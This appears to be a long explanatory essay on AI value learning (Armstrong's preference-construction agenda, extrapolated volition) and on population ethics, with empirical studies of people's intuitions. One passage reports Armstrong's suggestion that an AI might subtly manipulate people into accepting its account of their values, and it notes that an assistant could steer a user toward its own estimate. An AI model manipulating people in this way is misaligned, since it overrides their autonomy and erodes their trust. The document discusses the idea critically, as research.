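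Adding wishes together also favours compromise. If half an evening of either activity gave Ruth 70% of the benefit of a whole evening, writing until half past nine and then watching videos would score 0.7 × 55 + 0.7 × 50 = 73.5, which is better than a whole evening of either. Rules that only identify which of her wishes is the real one would not lead to this compromise.

The weights are harder to justify than the sums. People have never thought about many of the statements, so Armstrong would have the AI predict how strongly they would come to accept each one. Someone with no opinion on liposuction might end up against it if she first heard that lazy people use it to cheat, and in favour if she first heard that efficient people use it to save time. The AI would average over futures in which she has considered the question and the AI has not steered her. The result can depend on which futures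 those are and how likely each one is, which Armstrong called a critical problem he had not yet solved.

An AI that uses predicted weights can also treat giving up as insight. In Armstrong's example, a dieter thinks of himself as a disciplined person who will overcome his weaknesses. The AI foresees that he will find the diet miserable, give up and learn to accept himself, so it gives his wish to be slim a low weight from the start. If Ruth were likely to give up her novel after another year of failing to write it, the 55 she gives it might fall to 30, and the videos would outweigh it. She might be glad of this in a year, but today she would think the assistant had given up on her.

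### Building preferences from small comparisons

In 2019 Armstrong turned these ideas into a research agenda. He thought it had a 10% chance or a little more of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches. The agenda begins with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her own mental model of the world between two situations that differ in one respect. Ruth might think that she would rather have a finished chapter than not, or would rather be on the sofa than at her desk. She isn't ranking whole evenings or whole lives in either case.

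The theorem about behaviour does not rule out finding these comparisons, because they are events in Ruth's head. Armstrong says that counting them as her preferences is a normative assumption. Someone else could count only the comparisons she approves of, or only those that affect what she does.

At any moment Ruth has few such comparisons in mind, so the AI has to consider what she would think if someone asked her. Since asking a question can create the preference it is meant to reveal, Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", which are brief questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. The AI could ask whether she would rather finish a chapter tonight or see the end of a series, but not after spending an hour describing literary fame to her. Brief questions about strange situations are allowed, but the answers count for less because her ordinary concepts may not fit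 those situations.

The AI then groups similar comparisons, extends them to cases the person has not considered, and adds them up by weight. Wishes about other wishes adjust the weights, and the AI combines the highest-level ones first. It discards false beliefs. If Ruth wants to publish a novel because she thinks it will make her happy and admired, the AI records that she wants happiness and admiration. It would steer her away from the novel if publishing would bring neither.

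The result describes what she wants around a particular time, so it depends on how long a period the AI considers. If the AI considers only a few minutes around eight in the evening, her preference for the sofa will dominate. If it considers the whole day, it will also find her morning plan and her regret at midnight. Armstrong notes that a short period gives too much importance to passing urges, while a long one leaves more room for her wishes to drift or for someone to manipulate them.

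Armstrong describes the AI as constructing a person's preferences rather than discovering them. Some philosophers think there is one right answer about what a person values, but none of them has a reliable method for finding it, and Armstrong considers it dangerous to build a machine on the assumption that it will find one. One reader of the agenda pointed out that once the designers have fixed the procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the AI could check its answer. To prevent a disaster, Armstrong relies partly on the wide range of preferences that the procedure combines. If a person's wishes about pain and independence somehow combined into a reason to kill everyone, her strong wish that nobody do that would count heavily against it. He would also let people inspect the result before the AI acts on it.

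The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that anyone could carry out the step of extending comparisons to new cases. He values positive conscious experiences, for example, but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. That is a hard philosophical problem, and he didn't see how ordinary machine learning could solve it. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the difficulty belonged to an earlier step, in which the AI works out what people's concepts refer to.

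*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises the further problem that people often give advice about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed it. Ruth may judge well whether she would like a finished chapter but have poor ideas about how to combine ten thousand such judgments. If so, giving those ideas more weight would make the result worse.

### Asking a wiser Ruth

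Another approach leaves the combining to the person herself, under much better conditions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In a related proposal, often called indirect normativity, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined simulated people in an ideal environment with as long as they need to work out what is valuable. The AI would then follow their conclusion.

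The AI would predict what Ruth would say after perhaps a thousand years of quiet thought, in which she could read every novel she might have written. She might say that the book is worth the lost evenings. But after a thousand years without coming home tired, she may no longer understand why anyone would want to lie on a sofa.

Armstrong objects that such a process could fail in ways that people can already describe. The simulated people might be fooled by a future that looks wonderful but is terrible. They might give in to social pressure, or their strange surroundings might slowly change them for the worse. Since it makes sense to say that the process has gone wrong, its result cannot define what people value.

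Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect the result to be unconnected to people's values, since the simulated people would be trying as hard as they could to work those values out. Dai also asked how anyone now could do better if the simulated people failed under ideal conditions. Another reader added that the simulated people could think of Armstrong's worries too, and could seal off part of the process, watch it from outside and correct any failure they could foresee.

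Armstrong answered that the simulated people might notice a problem only after they had changed themselves. He had thought of some of these problems himself and did not trust other people to think of them, however ideal their surroundings. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone thought of them, but would also increase the risk from social pressure. He concluded that people today should settle as many questions about values as they can, because they share their own values more fully than they share those of their simulated successors. He thought technical questions should be left for later.

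Wei Dai's challenge is still a serious one, because fallible people will also write Armstrong's theory of values, with less time and information than a long reflection would give them. Long reflection may well provide better evidence about what people value than any other source. But evidence can mislead, and an AI that treated the result of the reflection as correct by definition would have no reason to look for signs that the reflection had gone wrong.

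### A town with two kinds of weather

Armstrong compares the methods to instruments in a town where every day is either sunny and calm or a snowstorm. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature all change together, so people can tell the weather from any one of them. If the town starts to get rainstorms and dull, windless days, the readings no longer match, because the instruments always measured different things.

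In ordinary life, people who regret something usually complain about it, try not to do it again and would condemn it on reflection, so a system could use any of these signs and get much the same answer. But a powerful AI might create conditions that nobody has experienced, including some that people would want, such as a world without poverty. In those conditions, each sign could lead to a different answer. Armstrong thinks it would then be a mistake to ask whether regret or speech is the better guide, since both may have lost most of their connection to what people value.

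Suppose the assistant could write Ruth's novel overnight, in her style. Both her words and her choices would favour the offer, because she has always said she wants to finish the novel, and she could now watch videos every evening. She would also have no missed evenings to regret. Yet she might feel that the assistant had taken the book from her. Until now, finishing a novel has always involved writing it, so neither her words nor her behaviour had to show which of the two she wanted.

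In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, its author gave a similar example about health. One person wants to be healthy, and another wants her organs to stay as they are. With present medicine, they make the same choices. If artificial bodies became available, the first might happily accept one and the second would refuse. A reader suggested that the AI could look for such cases in advance and ask people about them. The author replied that people contradict themselves about remote situations and often answer in ways that protect their self-image.

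These ways of measuring preferences also fail in familiar situations. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games in 1919, so their play did not reveal the usual wish to win. Witnesses lie in court, and people pay to be frightened at the cinema. Observers usually know when to distrust such evidence, and programmers could list the exceptions they know about, but an AI with only that list could not handle cases missing from it. Armstrong wants a theory of what values are that would explain why each exception exists and let the AI work out new ones. But his own theory starts from people's mental models, and Ruth's may not include a comparison between writing a novel and having a machine write it.

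### Who chooses the rule?

Asking Ruth to choose among these methods does not settle the matter, as Bernheim and Rangel explain. She has to choose between her choices at some particular time, and for the decision to affect tonight, she must make it before tonight's temptation is over. If she decides in advance, her decision is one more view from a distance, so it cannot show whether such views deserve priority. Someone could ask her to choose again, between that decision and the choice it overruled, but the same question could then be asked about her new answer, and her answers may not agree. She may favor whichever preference she has when asked, whether that is at breakfast or at eight o'clock.

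Armstrong stops the regress by having the AI start with a fixed method, chosen by its designers, for combining wishes. Ruth's wishes about the method can then modify it. A philosopher, for instance, might ask for more weight on simple principles. In 2018 Armstrong doubted that many people had firm views about the method, and suspected that those who did would mostly be trying to help some particular goal win. If he is right, the designers' starting method will decide the matter for nearly everyone.

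Some preferences are about the set of values that the method produces. If the method rewarded simplicity, it would strengthen a preference for simple values, because that preference is itself simple. A preference for complicated values is also simple, and would undermine itself. Other people want one principle to govern everything and would regard 99.99% of it as a failure, so a weighted sum cannot partly satisfy them. Armstrong avoids many of these self-referential loops by letting preferences affect only those at lower levels, but he leaves some kinds unsolved.

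A more practical loop arises if Ruth wants to agree with the assistant. Suppose that in a few years she is equally likely to care nothing about writing (0) or a great deal (10). The assistant averages these and acts on 5, which will be wrong by her own standards in either case. If it also counts her wish to agree with it, it can satisfy that wish by steering her towards 5.

Many people have the opposite wish and reject any account of their values because a machine produced it. If the assistant tells Ruth that she really wants to write, she may watch videos to show that she doesn't take orders, and her choice that evening will then be poor evidence of how much she values either activity. Armstrong reasons that if people would object equally strongly to every answer, their objection doesn't help the AI choose one. If they object more to some answers, or to some ways of reaching them, the AI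 can try to reduce the objection.

He suggests involving people in building the result, so that they are more willing to accept it. He also suggests that if the designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into agreeing. A reader objected that people who discovered this would rebel more and trust the AI less, and proposed letting people change the result whenever they liked. The designers would then have to decide whether Ruth could change it at eight in the evening.

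## How to rank futures with different numbers of people

An assistant that blocks Ruth's video site affects one person, who exists whatever it does, but a system that shapes the long run also affects who will exist. Suppose such a system advises a government on whether to subsidise childcare. A subsidy would lead some couples to have another child and others to have a child a year sooner. A child conceived a year sooner is a different person from the one the couple would otherwise have had, and will have different children. After a few centuries, hardly anyone alive under the subsidy would have existed without it. Recommending against the subsidy doesn't avoid the choice, because that also leads to one population instead of another.

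The system needs a population axiology to compare the two futures. This is a rule that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people at different levels of welfare. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that more modest software faces the same problem. A program that allocates a hospital's tests and doctors' time makes trade-offs between patients' lifespan, quality of life and fertility, even if nobody wrote them down. Eckersley also doubts that a system could avoid this problem by learning its ranking from people, because people's choices between futures conflict.

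### Four views

Welfare here means how good a whole life is for the person living it. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for her, and a life just above zero is barely worth living. If wᵢ is the welfare of person i and n is the number of people, three of the main views give a population the value V as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Total:}\quad & V=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\\ \text{Average:}\quad & V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\\ \text{Critical-level:}\quad & V=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-c)\end{aligned}$$

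On the total view, a world with more good lives contains more good, because a good life is good for whoever lives it. But ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 have a total of one trillion, so the view ranks slightly more than a trillion people at level 1 above them. Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. He imagined lives with little in them but potatoes and Muzak. Gustaf Arrhenius notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that Henry Sidgwick had already seen this implication in 1874.

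The average view ranks futures by how well people live on average, so the trillion people at 1 are far worse than the ten billion at 100. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, illustrates a problem with this view. Start with ten people at 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. The view therefore implies that it is better to add the person whose life is worse than nothing, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding miserable people can even count as an improvement. If ten people live at −100, adding ten more at −90 raises the average. The view also makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they are part of the average.

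The critical-level view counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a fixed level c. Like the total view, it counts each life separately, so the value of adding a person doesn't depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. With c at 25, no number of people at 1 can outweigh the ten billion at 100. But adding a hundred people at 20 then lowers the value by 500, while adding one person at −400 lowers it by only 425, so the view ranks adding one life of torture above adding a hundred lives that are worth living. Moving c towards zero weakens this result but brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough people just above c, with lives barely worth living, can outweigh the ten billion at 100.

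Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A person who is never born misses nothing, so on these views there is no reason to create her for her own sake. These views have no standard formula, but a simple version compares two futures by adding up the gains and losses of the people who exist in both.

Many people believe that the happiness a child would have is no reason to create her, but that the misery she would have is a strong reason not to. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. The simple version ignores the new child in both cases, so it gets the first judgement right and the second wrong. A designer could repair it by counting new miserable lives and still ignoring new happy ones. But then, if nobody alive today were affected, an empty future would count as better than one with ten billion happy people and a single miserable one.

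Another difficulty arises when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child whose welfare will be 40, or wait and have a different child whose welfare will be 80. Neither child exists in both outcomes, so the simple version implies that neither outcome is better. By the same reasoning, it would not matter whether people today left a flourishing world or a damaged one to the distant future, as long as different people would live in each.

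A value-learning system may move towards a person-affecting view without anyone choosing it. Eckersley notes that methods which pool the preferences of existing people may favour such views. Future people would then count only as far as people alive now care about them.

### The mere addition argument

The Repugnant Conclusion is also a problem for many people who don't add up welfare, because Parfit's mere addition argument derives it from judgements they share.

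Population A has ten people, each with a welfare of 100. Population A+ has the same ten people at 100 and another ten at 20, who live somewhere else and take nothing from the first ten. The extra lives are worth living, so adding them doesn't seem to make things worse. Population B has the same twenty people as A+, all at 65. It has a higher total than A+, a higher average and perfect equality, so B seems better than A+. If A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A.

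The same two steps work on B. We add twenty people at 13, then give all forty 42.25. Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with 65% of the previous level. After ten rounds there are 10,240 people at about 1.35 (Z in the table), and each population in the series is better than the one before.

| Population | Total | Average | Value with a critical level of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 750 |
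| A+: 10 people at 100, 10 at 20 | 1,200 | 60 | 700 |
| B: 20 people at 65 | 1,300 | 65 | 800 |
| Z: 10,240 people at about 1.35 | about 13,800 | about 1.35 | about −242,000 |

A+ is worse than A on the average view because the average falls, and on the critical-level view because 20 is below the critical level. The critical-level view still ranks B above A, and the series stops leading to better populations on that view only at the next round.

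Arrhenius uses a stronger version of the step to answer the objection that A+ is neither better nor worse than A because the two can't be compared. In this version, the original ten people rise from 100 to 101 when the others are added. A+ is then better for everyone in A, and it adds only lives worth living. B still has a higher total, a higher average and more equality than A+.

A different problem with the simple person-affecting view is that its rankings form a cycle. It ranks A+ equal to A, because the original ten are unaffected and the added ten don't count. It ranks B above A+, because the same twenty people exist in both, and the added ten gain 45 each while the original ten lose 35 each. But it ranks A above B, because only the original ten exist in both, and they are each 35 worse off in B.

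### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Perhaps one of the argument's steps is simply wrong. Adding people at 20 creates inequality, and some philosophers reject the step for that reason. Arrhenius therefore looked for weaker conditions that would be harder to deny, and proved in six theorems that no ranking can meet them all. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, sets out the sixth, which has five conditions:

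- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then the equal population is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: making one life slightly worse is acceptable if it lifts enough other lives from barely good to excellent.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss for one of the best-off people is acceptable if it lifts enough of the worst-off people to her new level.
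- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding good lives, however many or few.
- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of awful lives such that adding enough excellent lives to any population is at least as good as adding the awful lives along with any number of barely good ones.

To see the conflict, let excellent lives be at 100, awful lives at −100 and barely good lives at 1, 2 or 3. The conditions require only that certain numbers of lives be enough, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that one bad or awful life is enough for the last two conditions, and that 10,000 excellent lives are enough for Weak Quality Addition. Suppose also that lifting 1,000 people from 3 to 100 makes up for one person's fall from 3 to −100, in many slight steps, and that lifting ten million people from 1 to 2 makes up for 12,000 people's fall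 from 100 to 2.

| Population | Why it is at least as good as the one in the next row |
|---|---|
| 11,000 people at 100, 1,001 at 3 | Weak Quality Addition: 10,000 excellent lives are at least as good an addition as one awful life and any number at 3 |
| 1,000 at 100, 10,010,999 at 3, one at −100 | General Non-Extreme Priority: the 1,000 excellent lives make up for the awful one |
| 10,012,000 at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it strictly better |
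| 10,012,000 at 2 | Non-Elitism: the gains of ten million people make up for the losses of 12,000 |
| 12,000 at 100, 10,000,000 at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism: adding good lives is at least as good as adding a bad one |
| 12,000 at 100, one at −1 | General Non-Extreme Priority leads back to the top row: 1,000 people fall to 3 and the bad life rises to 3 |

Together, the rows imply that the population at the top is better than itself. Other numbers would produce the same circular ranking, because the conditions guarantee that some numbers work at every step.

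Each of the additive views must reject at least one ranking in the circle. The total view rejects the one in the top row, since ten million people at 3 add up to far more than 10,000 at 100, even with an awful life included. The average view, and a critical-level view with c at 25, violate Weak Non-Sadism because they rank adding one person at −1 above adding ten million at 1.

*One more axiological impossibility theorem* (Arrhenius, 2009) points out that all earlier results included a condition ruling out the Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone who accepted that conclusion could escape them. The sixth theorem has no such condition. To escape it in the same way, one must accept that adding awful lives along with enough barely good ones can be better than adding any number of excellent lives.

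*Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* says the theorems appear to prove that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent and that at least one of them is false. If the people training a system hold all five beliefs, they will give it judgements like those in the table. No set of numbers can fit these judgements, just as none could fit the self-torturer's choices. A system that must assign a single number to each future will contradict some of those judgements, and the training data won't show which ones to contradict.

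### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to reject the Repugnant Conclusion. They argue that nobody can picture a trillion lives, and that people who try to imagine a life barely worth living may instead picture a bad one.

In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agree that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the field's central goal. Some signed because they believe the conclusion is true, others because they treat it as one consideration among many, and others because they doubt that it makes sense. Their statement counts against designing a system on the assumption that experts have ruled the conclusion out, though it doesn't establish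 that the conclusion is true.

The dispute may also matter less in practice than in theory. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that policymakers can often proceed without settling it, because rival views frequently recommend the same policies. That is reassuring for the choices governments face now, but less so for a system powerful enough to choose between a small, very happy civilisation and an enormous, drab one.

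The total view also has more extreme implications. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill compares a future with a billion galaxies of bliss to one with a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering. Under the total view, the second future is better if it also contains enough lives barely worth living.

MacAskill raises another problem, which could become practical if digital minds are possible. Nearly all existing views, including the average view, imply that the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find whichever kind of mind produces the most welfare per unit of resources and copy it as often as physics allows. They imply this because they are based only on welfare levels, and variety doesn't count.

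### Denying that welfare falls in small steps

The circle in the table depends on moving people from 100 to 2 by a series of slight losses. Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson have pointed out that all six of Arrhenius's theorems rely on the assumption that such a series exists. Thornley uses a story by the philosopher Roger Crisp to show why someone might doubt this assumption. In the story, a soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77, or the life of an oyster, which feels mild pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. Many people think each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

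A lexical view allows for this by giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods, such as love, autonomy and meaning, and one for lower goods, such as bodily pleasure. The population with the larger total of higher goods is better, and lower goods matter only if there is a tie. Such a view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if lives barely worth living contain no higher goods. It also satisfies all five of the theorem's conditions as stated in words. The circle breaks at Non-Elitism, because somewhere between 100 and 2 the best-off people lose their higher goods. That loss is too large for Non-Elitism to require that some number of small pleasures make up for it.

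One objection is that love and autonomy seem to come in small amounts too. Thornley doesn't think this is decisive, since nobody knows exactly what makes a life good. His own objection uses risk. Suppose it is acceptable to raise one person's risk of losing her autonomy by one in a million if a thousand other people each get a small pleasure. After a million such steps, each benefiting a different thousand people, she is certain to lose her autonomy and a billion people have a small pleasure. If every step is acceptable and the ranking is transitive, the whole exchange is acceptable too, which the lexical view denies.

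A defender of a lexical ranking would have to say that no amount of small pleasure could justify even the tiniest extra risk. Thornley gives the example of a risk of one in 10¹⁰⁰. If a coin had that chance of landing heads, and someone had flipped it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, it would almost certainly never have landed heads. Real policies always carry some risk, so this is a serious objection to building a lexical ranking into a machine that chooses policies.

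The rival views also have problems. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, argues that views on which enough good lives can outweigh anything must either leave many futures unranked against each other or draw a sharp line between good and bad lives. If they draw a sharp line, the pain of two extra hangnails could determine whether a long and turbulent life makes the world better or worse.

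### Leaving some futures unranked

Parfit's last attempt to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion relied on imprecise comparisons. For example, he thought the most plausible view was that Einstein and Bach were imprecisely equal in genius, and that knowing all the facts would not make the comparison more exact. Imprecise equality isn't transitive. Einstein could be imprecisely equal to Mozart, and Mozart to the physicist Niels Bohr, even if Einstein was a greater genius than Bohr.

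Parfit applied this to a version of the mere addition argument with smaller differences, in which some people have a welfare level of 101 and others 95, and the next step puts everyone at 99. He suggested that this step might not be an improvement, even though it raises equality and total welfare, because the best things in the best lives get slightly worse. If the two populations are only imprecisely equal, the series does not show that Z is better than A. Parfit admitted that this claim was implausible in itself, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe.

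Arrhenius replies that the people who rise from 95 to 99 may gain more of the best things than the others lose, in which case no values conflict. He also describes a life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering, which might be barely worth living overall. Such a life contains the best things, so Parfit's appeal to their loss doesn't rule out a huge population of these lives. If that population is better than A, a drab population of the same size with slightly higher welfare must be better still, and the Repugnant Conclusion follows. Parfit acknowledged these "roller-coaster" lives but left the questions they raise for another time.

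Another way to leave gaps is to use a range of critical levels and rank one future above another only if it does better at every level in the range. Thornley proves that this leaves alarmingly large gaps. Suppose the range is 0 to 25, heaven has 100 people at 100, and hell has 100 people at −100. Then suppose heaven gains 1,001 people at 5, whose lives have some good in them and nothing bad. At a critical level of 25, heaven is worth −12,520 and hell −12,500. Heaven is still far ahead at a critical level of 0, but because it is behind at 25, this view no longer ranks it above hell.

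Eckersley nevertheless favours incomplete rankings for high-stakes systems, and proves that at least two comparisons in each circle of judgements must stay unsettled. If A+ is definitely at least as good as A, and B is definitely better than A+, then B is definitely better than A, so designers can't leave only that last comparison open. The system needs some other way of deciding what to do when unsettled comparisons come up.

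### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels draw a more radical lesson from these circles, suggesting that "better than" isn't transitive. Z could be better than Y, Y better than X and so on down to A, while A is better than Z. All of the separate judgements could then be true.

Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, shows that a version of the paradox remains without transitivity. He replaces transitivity with a weaker requirement, that in any set of options at least one is no worse than any of the others. A circular ranking violates this requirement too, because whatever the system picks, another option is better.

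It might help to stop ranking outcomes and ask only which actions are wrong. What is wrong can depend on which other options are available, so judgements about pairs need not add up to a circle. But Arrhenius constructs a paradox here as well. In numbers, suppose an agent has four options:

- 10 people at 100
- 10 people at 101 and 10,000 at 1
- 10,010 people at 2
- 10,010 people at 3

Choosing to have everyone at a welfare level of 2 is wrong, because the same number of people could all be at 3. If so, it is also wrong to choose the option with 10 people at 101 and the rest much lower, which has as many people as the option at 2 but a lower average and great inequality. Having only 10 people, all at 100, must then be wrong too, because the option with 101 is better for those 10 and adds only lives worth living. But if choosing this small population of excellent lives is wrong, choosing any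 population with lives barely worth living, including the one at 3, must be wrong too, which makes all four options wrong.

Arrhenius finds it implausible that someone could have no morally permissible option. Others might accept that such choices exist. A machine facing one would still have to do something, and a theory on which every option is equally wrong would not help it choose.

### Two recent proposals

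Sakamoto proves that a ranking can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion while treating everyone impartially, favouring equality and counting any gain as an improvement if nobody loses. His rule adds two quantities. The first rises with total welfare but never passes a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product of all n welfare levels), which is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

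Suppose the ceiling is 50. Ten people at 100 have a geometric mean of 100, and no population of people at 1 can have a value above 51, so the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But adding one person at zero to the ten makes the geometric mean zero, and the value then can't exceed 50 however happy the others become. Sakamoto shows that no ranking can avoid both conclusions and meet even weak versions of the other requirements if it also lets large enough gains to the others make up for adding one person at zero. He doesn't regard his rule as an acceptable solution.

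MacAskill signed the 2021 statement, but he still tries to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with his saturation view, on which variety makes a world better. In its simplest version, all possible experiences fall into nine types, arranged in a grid. An excellent experience lights up its own cell and the neighbouring ones, while a barely good experience lights up only the central cell. If a cell receives x units of welfare, its brightness is x/(x+1), so one unit gives 0.5, three give 0.75, and no amount gives 1. The value of the world is the total brightness, minus a similar total for suffering.

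Barely good experiences contribute less than 1 in total, however many there are, while a large and varied population of excellent ones can approach 9. The step from A+ towards Z therefore fails, because replacing excellent lives with barely good ones darkens most of the grid. On this view, a varied population is also better than endless copies of one happy mind.

The view depends heavily on the rule that barely good experiences can light only a small area. MacAskill offers some independent support for this rule, such as the thought that creative insight has no barely good version. But he also defends it by arguing that it gives acceptable results, including avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. A designer who adopted the view would build in his judgement about which results are acceptable as a normative assumption. And if the view counts experiences instead of whole lives, as MacAskill prefers,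 it still accepts a huge population of roller-coaster lives.

If a world already contains a vast amount of one kind of suffering, more of the same barely changes the brightness. Adding a trillion more victims could then be better than doing nothing, as long as one barely good life were added too. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. He could avoid it by letting the badness of suffering add up without limit while the value of happiness saturates, but then the smallest chance of enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any amount of bliss.

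## What people's judgements can teach about population ethics

A system can learn little about population axiology from people, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't want to choose one. Possible people make no choices for the system to learn from. A couple's decision about whether to have a third child shows whether they want another child, but not whether they think a happy life is worth creating for its own sake.

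Most other decisions leave the number of people unchanged, so they cannot distinguish the leading theories. The table shows how three of those theories value four outcomes.

| Outcome | Total | Average | Value with a critical level of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 50 | 500 | 50 | 250 |
| 10 people at 60 | 600 | 60 | 350 |
| 10 people at 70 | 700 | 70 | 450 |
| 20 people at 40 | 800 | 40 | 300 |

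All three views rank the first three outcomes in the same order because, when the number of people is fixed, the average is the total divided by a constant and the critical-level value is the total minus a constant. So a system could watch a million decisions about how to treat ten existing patients and get no evidence about which view the doctors hold. The rankings differ for the outcome with twenty people, which comes first on the total view, third on the critical-level view and last on the average view.

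Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, built an experiment around this difficulty. They asked 115 British adults to divide a health budget between two groups. In the first ten rounds both groups existed. In the other twelve, only one did, and the participant decided whether to bring the second into existence. The economists then fitted each person's choices to a formula:

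$$W=N^{\beta}\,(h-\tau)$$

N is the number of people, h is their average health after a deduction for inequality, and τ is a critical level on a health scale from 0 to 100. At β = 1 the person cares about total welfare, and at β = 0 about average welfare. This β is unrelated to the one used for present bias. Neither β nor τ can affect the choice when N is the same for every option, so only the last twelve rounds, where N differs between options, can be used to estimate them.

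Among the 79 people whose choices the formula described better than chance, 63% appeared to maximise total welfare, 22% average welfare and 15% a mixture. Just over half had a critical level above zero. These figures exclude the other 36 participants, some of whom may have had views that the formula can't represent. Six of the 115 never created the second group, although in some rounds doing so would have raised both total and average health.

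### Is a happy life worth creating?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked more direct questions in nine online experiments with Americans. They report 5,776 participants, but the figures for the separate experiments add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 passed the checks.

Two of the experiments tested whether people accept the asymmetry between creating happy and miserable lives. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, and rated on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better) how adding one more person would affect it. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. These scores are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, so participants thought the happy addition roughly as good as the unhappy one was bad.

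The other experiment, with 369 people, varied the size of the existing population. Adding the happy person scored 5.64 if the world was empty and 4.74 if it already held ten billion neutral people. Adding the unhappy person scored 2.38 in the empty world and 3.14 in the full one. These answers fit no simple theory. On the total view, the size of the existing population makes no difference to the value of adding someone, while on the average view, adding one person to ten billion changes almost nothing.

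Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, used a more familiar situation, in which a couple with two children are deciding whether to conceive a third. Respondents said whether each of several facts counts morally for having the child, against it, or not at all. Nearly three quarters thought it would matter if the child's life would be very happy, and also if it would be very unhappy. Caviola and colleagues put the share who held the strict asymmetry at 15%. Respondents who did better on three trick arithmetic questions, a standard test of whether people check their first answer, were more likely to say that the child's happiness matters.

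Philosophers who defend the asymmetry often appeal to common sense, and these results weaken that appeal. The results are consistent with a milder version, in which happiness counts for less than misery, and Spears found some support for it.

### How much happiness outweighs suffering

People gave suffering more weight than happiness when Caviola and colleagues asked them about whole populations. In the first experiment, 474 people imagined a world where each inhabitant felt either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured. On average, they said 76% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Participants who instead imagined lives that mixed the two states said people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

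The next experiment, with 356 people, varied the intensity of happiness and unhappiness. On its scale, 1 is very mild happiness, 100 is the greatest bliss imaginable, and negative numbers are the equivalent levels of unhappiness. The table gives the average share of happy people that participants required.

| | To outweigh extreme suffering | To outweigh mild suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | 72% | 62% |
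| Mild happiness | 82% | 65% |

Participants responded to the intensity of happiness and suffering, but far less than the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, would require. On that view, if mild counts as 1 and extreme as 100, mild happiness outweighs extreme suffering only when more than 99% of people are happy, whereas extreme happiness outweighs mild suffering even when only 1% are happy.

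In a third experiment, 278 people accepted that happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity. On average, they still wanted 62% of people to be happy. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. A system that used the average would give suffering about 1.6 times the weight of happiness, although many of the people it learned from gave them equal weight.

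The extra weight on suffering also conflicts with the symmetrical answers about adding one person. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, suspects that the wording explains this. Respondents had to say how many happy people would make a world positive overall. If they had been asked how many unhappy people would make it negative, they might again have required a clear majority. If so, they weigh happiness and suffering equally but want a margin before calling a world positive or negative.

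### Average or total?

Caviola and colleagues ran four experiments comparing whole civilisations. In the first, 789 people chose between two civilisations that differed only in size, with one ten times larger than the other. Someone who cared only about average happiness would have no preference. On a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilisation, participants favoured 10,000 happy people over 1,000 (5.12), but they slightly favoured one billion over ten billion (3.71). When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages, but several participants still mentioned crowding.

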